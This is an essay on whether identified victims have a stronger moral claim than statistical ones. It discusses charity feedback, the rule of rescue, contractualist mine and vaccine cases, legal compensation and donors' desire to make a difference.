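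Suppose a Kiva user picks a seamstress and puts $25 toward her loan for a sewing machine. She already has the machine, and would have kept it if the user had picked someone else. The $25 goes to the local lender, which can use it to make another loan. Kiva could truthfully tell users that their money helps a lender make loans like hers, but not that it bought her machine. When the seamstress repays her loan, the user gets accurate feedback about her but doesn't learn what the $25 changed.

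A charity that writes "your $50 becomes $100" should be able to explain what would happen to the matching $50 if the donor gave nothing. If the charity would receive it anyway, the donor has added only $50.

Child sponsors often get letters and photographs as the child grows up. If she finishes school, her sponsor may feel that the money worked, but she might have finished without it. If she drops out, the sponsorship may still have kept her in school two years longer. A charity could compare sponsored children with similar children without sponsors, and tell every sponsor the average difference, such as an extra year of school per child. In Niehaus's model, a sponsor who was happy with the photographs would rather not read the comparison.

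## Whether identified people have a stronger claim to help

Experiments can show whether donors favour identified victims, but not whether they should. The larger studies suggest that this preference is close to zero, but identified people might still have a stronger claim to help that donors overlook. If the preference is in fact large, donors may be wrong to have it.

The argument for giving identified and statistical lives equal weight is that every statistical death will be the death of a particular person. A child who dies for lack of a mosquito net loses as much as a child who dies in a well. Suppose a coastguard gets distress calls from two sinking boats with one person aboard each, and hears only one of their names before the radios fail. Knowing that person's name is no reason to rescue them first, because the other person stands to lose just as much.

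This seems right when anonymous people are in as much danger as identified ones. But many programmes lower a small risk for a whole group, and perhaps nobody in the group is certain to die. The better arguments for giving identified people priority rely on this difference in risk rather than on whether we know who they are.

Identified victims can also differ from statistical ones in other ways. A trapped miner may spend days expecting to die, and his workmates may stop trusting an employer who leaves him there. Hammitt and Treich add that a society may protect identified victims to show that it is compassionate and unwilling to sacrifice the few for the many. These reasons could justify spending somewhat more on a rescue, but they would hardly justify letting ten people die to save one.

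### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 to describe the imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals from avoidable death. Verweij (2015) notes in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* that people sometimes invoke the rule in debates about health-care priorities. *The rule of rescue* (2003) discusses how this imperative conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis, and whether people act on it from duty or from sympathy.

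Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, distinguishes the rule as a fact about psychology from the rule as a moral principle. Most people find it intolerable to stand by while someone near them dies, and often it really would be wrong. But the feeling alone can't show that standing by would be worse than letting two strangers die elsewhere, so someone who defends the rule as a moral principle needs another reason for it.

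*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* rejects the idea that being identified gives people a stronger claim to help. It suggests instead that people who face a high risk of an early death have priority, because everyone should have the chance of a reasonably long life. This would explain why a child trapped in a well has a strong claim, but it gives less support for rescuing her instead of preventing malaria. Most children who die of malaria are under five, so they lose their chance of a long life too. But before they fall ill, each of them appears to face only a small risk, unlike the child in the well.

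### Ten rescuers for one miner

The medical ethicist Tony Hope thinks this difference in risk is the most powerful reason for paying more to save an identified life. Kelleher illustrates the argument with a country of 300 million people, where a programme cuts everyone's risk of dying from a disease from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. It prevents 30 deaths, but lowers each person's risk only by as much as one car trip raises it for the average American. People accept that risk when they drive to buy a cupcake, so they could reasonably accept it so that the money can treat a dying patient instead.

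Hope still rejects the argument, using an imaginary mine rescue in which each rescuer is safer in a larger party. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Anyone who has decided to help would prefer to join the largest rescue party, but that party loses about ten people to save one. Hope concludes that a health service does much the same when it pays for dialysis instead of a preventive drug that would save more lives. The number of deaths is easy to overlook because each person's risk is small.

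Kelleher agrees that small individual risks don't weaken the case for prevention, but thinks the analogy with Hope's rescue party is imperfect. The rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a health service that doesn't fund a preventive drug leaves people with a risk they already had. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help. People can also often lower their own risk of heart disease through diet and exercise, while the rescuers have no similar way to lower theirs.

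The first gap doesn't help the defender of rescue much, because the patient who needs dialysis was already ill too, and a health service that refuses to treat him is also failing to help. The second is a fair point about heart disease, which people can make less likely by exercising, but a two-year-old can't protect herself from malaria.

### Concentrated and spread-out risks

Another argument for priority comes from contractualism, the theory that an action is right if the agent could justify it to every person it affects. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed its best-known version. Contractualists compare the claims of individuals one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose a doctor can either save Ann's life or cure a billion people's mild headaches. Nobody with a headache has a claim as strong as Ann's, so the doctor should save her.

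Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, applies similar reasoning to risk in a case that Kelleher retells. Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets. Five other people each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying of the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either choice saves one life in expectation, but Daniels thinks the obligation to Alice is stronger. He thinks this is even clearer if she needs 1,000 tablets that could instead remove a 0.1% risk for each of 1,000 people.

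Since the expected values are equal, someone who prefers to save Alice has to think that her greater danger matters in itself.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a case by the philosopher Johann Frick in which prevention is expected to save more lives than rescue. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives in expectation.

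Frick takes what philosophers call the "ex ante" view, judging the options by what each person could object to beforehand. Jones will certainly die if nobody rescues him, whereas improving the mine would reduce each of the others' risk by only 2 percentage points. Jones has the strongest claim, so the company should rescue him.

Other contractualists take the "ex post" view, which judges a choice by what people could object to after the outcome. If the company rescues Jones and two miners later die in accidents that a safer mine would have prevented, each of the two has lost as much as Jones would have. Scanlon lets the number of people break ties between equally strong claims, so on Frick's reading the ex post view requires the company to let Jones die.

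Rüger replies that this treats an average as though it were certain. The safer mine has only about a 60% chance of saving two or more people, with a 27% chance of saving exactly one and a 13% chance of saving nobody. An ex post contractualist can take these probabilities into account and might still rescue Jones.

Frick's approach has a more serious problem when the mine is larger. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, but each miner's claim would be as small as before. With a million, it would save 20,000, and the ex ante view would still favour Jones. Frick concedes that the view "goes too far" here and adds a separate principle about the total loss of life. Rüger calls this ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could use the same principle to avoid their own problems.

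The concession matters more to donors than the theory does. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, the money for a $1 million rescue would save about 180 people if spent on mosquito nets. Even a donor who agrees with Frick about Jones and the 100 miners therefore has little reason to fund the rescue instead.

If no identified person needs the money, contractualists can support prevention, choosing the programme that does the most for any one individual. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues on these grounds for giving to the Against Malaria Foundation instead of to projects that reduce the risk of human extinction.

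### Three vaccines

The two ways of judging can also give opposite answers when everyone starts in the same position. In another of Frick's cases, which Rüger sets out, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

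Suppose that a healthy life has a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg has a value of 8, and death has a value of 0. For any one child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Parents who cared only about their own child would choose Vaccine 2. On the ex ante view, that makes it the right choice, because doctors can tell every family that it was best for their child given what anyone knew at the time.

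But about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so doctors should choose Vaccine 1. The table compares these answers with the result of adding up everyone's expected well-being.

| Choice | Ex ante | Ex post | Total expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
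| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 2 | Probably either | Either |

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to the same expected number of deaths. Frick thinks the difference between them still matters morally, because choosing Vaccine 3 means abandoning particular children whom doctors know it will not help.

The philosopher Caspar Hare also supports doing what is best for each person, judged before the outcome is known. In *Should we wish well to all?* (2016), he argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts may add up to an act towards a group. A doctor who can justify giving Vaccine 2 to one child can therefore justify giving it to a million. This is a strong argument for Vaccine 2, but it can't settle whether to rescue Jones, because the rescue is best for him and the safety work is best for everyone else.

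### When the list of names is lost

Rüger changes the third vaccine to test whether names matter. Doctors have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but the computer has lost the list of their names. Each child now appears to have the same 0.1% risk as with Vaccine 2, so on the ex ante view the vaccine becomes acceptable. If a technician recovers the list, the vaccine becomes unacceptable again. The same children would die in either case, so it is hard to believe that the list determines whether the vaccine is acceptable.

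In Rüger's other case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot Zeta, whose box is made of ordinary glass, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but injure the people inside. Each injury would lower the value of that person's life from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither the hostages nor the person who must choose knows who is in the weak one. For each hostage, the value of shooting at the 25 strong boxes is

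1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52,

and the value of shooting at the weak one is

25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62.

Every hostage should therefore prefer that the villain shoot at the weak box. On the ex ante view, he should do so, even though Zeta then dies because nobody can see that she is the one who will die.

Rüger's cases are convincing evidence that not knowing a person's name shouldn't change what people owe her. But they don't show that the villain should spare her. Someone who adds up well-being would let her die in both versions, since 25 injuries of 0.5 come to 12.5, more than the 10 she would lose, while someone who judges by outcomes would save her in both. The two approaches disagree about aggregation, but agree that whether the glass is clear makes no difference.

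In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. This might give some weight to being in great danger without making it important whether the person in danger can be named.

### Choosing a policy before the accident

Always giving priority to rescue leads to more deaths over time if spending the money on safety would have prevented more. Suppose that the owners of 100 mines must each choose between rescuing one trapped miner and improving safety for 100 others. If they always pay for the rescue, about 300 miners will die in later accidents. If they always pay for safety, the 100 trapped miners and about 100 others will die, for a total of about 200.

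The ex ante view itself supports the safety policy if the miners choose before anyone is trapped. With 101 miners in each mine, each has a 1 in 101 chance of being the one who gets trapped. The overall risk of death for each is then about 3.0% under the rescue policy and

1/101 × 1 + 100/101 × 0.01 ≈ 2.0%

under the safety policy. Every miner should vote for safety in the morning, although Frick's reasoning would favour a rescue once Jones is trapped in the afternoon. Jones's interests have changed because he has learned that he was unlucky.

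One reply is that miners may value the promise of rescue itself. They might feel safer and work more willingly for a company that would never abandon them. A company could consider this when setting its policy, but the benefit would have to be large to make up for the extra deaths.

A better reply is that many people in need never had an equal chance of being in either group. A child with a severe genetic disease was never one of the healthy children who would have benefited if the money had gone to prevention. Telling her parents that she would have agreed to the policy in her own interest would mislead them.

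HIV programmes face a version of this problem, because the same drugs can treat people who have the virus and protect people who don't. *Given financial constraints it would be unethical to divert* concludes that where there aren't enough drugs for everyone who already has HIV, it would be unethical to take them from these patients for prevention. The patients will probably die without the drugs, while people at risk can often protect themselves in other ways. But the conclusion would be much harder to defend if using the same drugs for prevention saved several times as many people, even after allowing for other means of protection.

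### Wronging nobody in particular

Some people might think they owe less to statistical victims because no particular person could complain of neglect. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) begins with wrongs that have a definite victim, such as feeding someone contaminated meat or ignoring an SOS. Hare says the paper is about whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that nobody is worse off as a result.

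Not knowing who would have been helped is, on its own, a bad excuse for not helping. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd wrongs the person he hits, even if he never learns who it was. Likewise, if a donor keeps $5,500 instead of donating it for bed nets, and a child dies who would have lived with a net, that child is worse off whether or not anyone can identify her.

The excuse is more interesting if it is pure chance which children an infected mosquito bites, with nothing settled in advance. Perhaps no child could then truthfully say that the gift would have saved her, only that it would have improved her chances.

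But a similar excuse would cover some obvious wrongs. Suppose two swimmers are drowning and a man on the pier has one rope. If he throws it, one of them will catch it, but the wind will determine which. He walks away and both drown. We can't say of either swimmer that the man would have saved them, but nobody would accept this as a defence. He denied each of them a good chance of living, and one more person died than if he had thrown the rope.

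### Decisions by governments

Daniels initially thought the preference for identified victims had no moral force, but arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it. He sees this as a problem for political philosophy, because a government has to adopt some policy even if its citizens have good reasons for different ones.

An official who reasonably disagrees with many taxpayers shouldn't just impose their own view. But without a rule, the money may go to whichever patient appears on television. It would be fairer to set rules before anyone knows which patients they will affect, publish the reasons and let patients appeal. A health service could decide in advance to pay up to twice as much to save a patient in immediate danger as to prevent a death. People who want no priority for such patients, or much more, could still object, but they would know how many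 additional deaths the rule was expected to cause.

People can reasonably disagree about whether to help Alice or the five others, because the expected number of lives at stake is one either way. Rescuing one person is much less reasonable when the same money would almost certainly save 180.

Economists can't settle the dispute by asking what people would pay. Hammitt and Treich show that benefit-cost analysis doesn't systematically favour identified lives and can favour statistical ones. People who each pay a little for a small cut in risk can together pay $10 million to save one expected life, as in the Environmental Protection Agency's example, but a trapped man with savings of $100,000 can't pay more than that for his own rescue.

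Benefit-cost analysis can approve or reject a dangerous project depending on whether people know who will be killed. Hammitt and Treich discuss a puzzle by the philosopher John Broome, in which a construction project will kill one worker. If nobody knows which one, the workers may all accept a modest payment for the risk. If everybody knows, that worker may refuse any sum, and the project then fails the test. One worker dies in both cases, but the results differ because the analysis measures welfare in money, which is worth very little to someone who expects to die.

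### Victims who cannot make a claim

The law may also give less protection to people whose deaths nobody can trace to a cause. Suppose that cancer normally kills 100 people a year in a city, and that pollution from a factory raises the number to 120. Each death has a 20/120, or 17%, chance of being due to the factory. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If these figures are the only evidence, all 120 families will lose their cases, and the factory's owner will pay nothing for the 20 additional deaths.

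If the cancer is rarer and the factory raises deaths from 5 to 25, each death has an 80% chance of being due to the pollution. All 25 families could win, although the factory again killed only 20 people. The factory therefore has a strong reason to avoid causing the rare cancer and little reason to avoid causing the common one. Regulators can correct this by charging for the pollution, since they only have to estimate how many deaths it causes in total.

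*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists, who judge risks only beforehand, can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation. On this view, if Vaccine 2 was in every child's interest beforehand, the doctors' choice was justified even to the children who died. Yet many people would think the survivors, who benefited from the same gamble, owe those children's families something.

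Victims of rare catastrophes may get too little protection for a related reason. In a paper on "unpredictable" statistical lives, summarised by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that society takes more care to prevent deaths from many small, independent events than deaths from a single unlikely catastrophe. This is partly because low probabilities are hard to estimate and partly because people can have rational incentives to neglect them.

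Suppose one company's product kills about 100 people every year, while another company's laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year. If courts can trace every death and award $10 million for each, the first company expects to pay $1 billion a year. But if the second has only $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that in an epidemic, so its expected cost is $100,000 a year. It will probably operate for 50 years without killing anyone, and until an epidemic happens there is no victim who can sue.

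### Donors who want to have made a difference themselves

Donors who give equal weight to statistical lives may still want to be confident that their own gift saved somebody. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish this wish from benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. The two often lead to the same choice, but can lead to different ones when the result of a gift is uncertain.

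In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between nets and treatment for parasitic worms. He thinks nets do slightly more good on average, but that each programme has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to nets, his money has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting it lowers that chance to 25% if the two risks are independent, but also slightly lowers the expected benefit.

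A donor who dislikes this risk can also prefer a much smaller gift that is sure to work. Suppose her satisfaction is the square root of the number of lives she saves. Saving one life for certain gives her a satisfaction of 1, while a 40% chance of saving four gives her an average of 0.4 × √4 = 0.8. She therefore saves the one, although the other gift would save 1.6 lives on average. By the same rule, she would rather supply one net for certain than have a 1% chance of triggering an order for 1,000.

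Greaves and colleagues object that such a donor can prefer an option that is worse for the people she wants to help. Suppose that if she does nothing, 10 people will survive if a coin lands heads and nobody will survive if it lands tails. She can choose between two programmes:

| Survivors | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Programme A | 20 | 10 |
| Programme B | 10 | 25 |

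Programme A gives an equal chance of 10 or 20 survivors, and B gives an equal chance of 10 or 25, so B is clearly better for the people in danger. But compared with doing nothing, A always saves 10 people, while B has an equal chance of saving nobody or 25. The donor's satisfaction is the square root of the number of people she saves, so it averages √10 ≈ 3.2 from A and 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 from B, and she chooses A.

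Donors who think this way can also defeat their shared aim. Suppose two donors can each fund either a safe programme that saves 15 people or one of two risky programmes. Exactly one of the risky programmes will work, saving 40 people, but nobody knows which. Each donor chooses the safe programme to avoid the risk that their own gift achieves nothing, and together they save 30 people. If each had funded a different risky programme, they would certainly have saved 40.

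The best defence of these donors is that they want meaningful lives as well as a better world. Someone who has given up years of holidays to support a programme that failed may reasonably feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that the wish for meaning is always wrong, but they think it is incoherent to seek meaning through benevolence and then act in ways that a benevolent person would reject. Their argument is more convincing against donors who say they only want to help than against those who openly want something for themselves as well. Even so, the second group should admit that other people may die as a result of their choice.

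Donors can have better reasons to prefer a safer gift. They may distrust a rough estimate, or worry that a programme could hurt people. In *Risky Giving*, Pummer discusses the second worry, which is different from the fear of achieving nothing. For example, aid might draw people away from their livelihoods or strengthen a corrupt official.

Pummer thinks it matters who bears the risk of being killed by a treatment. In his first example, 100 people have an illness that only 20% would survive. A drug in the water supply raises each patient's chance of survival to 80%, after allowing for a side effect that may kill them. In his second example, a different drug raises it to 90%, but 100 healthy people also drink the water. Each of them has a 10% chance of dying from the drug. Both drugs lead to 60 more survivors on average. Many people who reject simply adding up the lives saved and lost would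 find the first drug easier to justify, because everyone who bears the risk also gets a better chance of survival.

Pummer thinks the Against Malaria Foundation does well by this standard. Its work involves relatively little risk of serious harm, and most people who face that risk also have a chance of benefiting. The exceptions may include people who depend on fish stocks that others deplete by fishing with the bed nets. A passer-by who pulls a child from a shallow pond hardly has to worry about harming anyone else, and this reason for confidence in the rescue doesn't depend on knowing who the child is.
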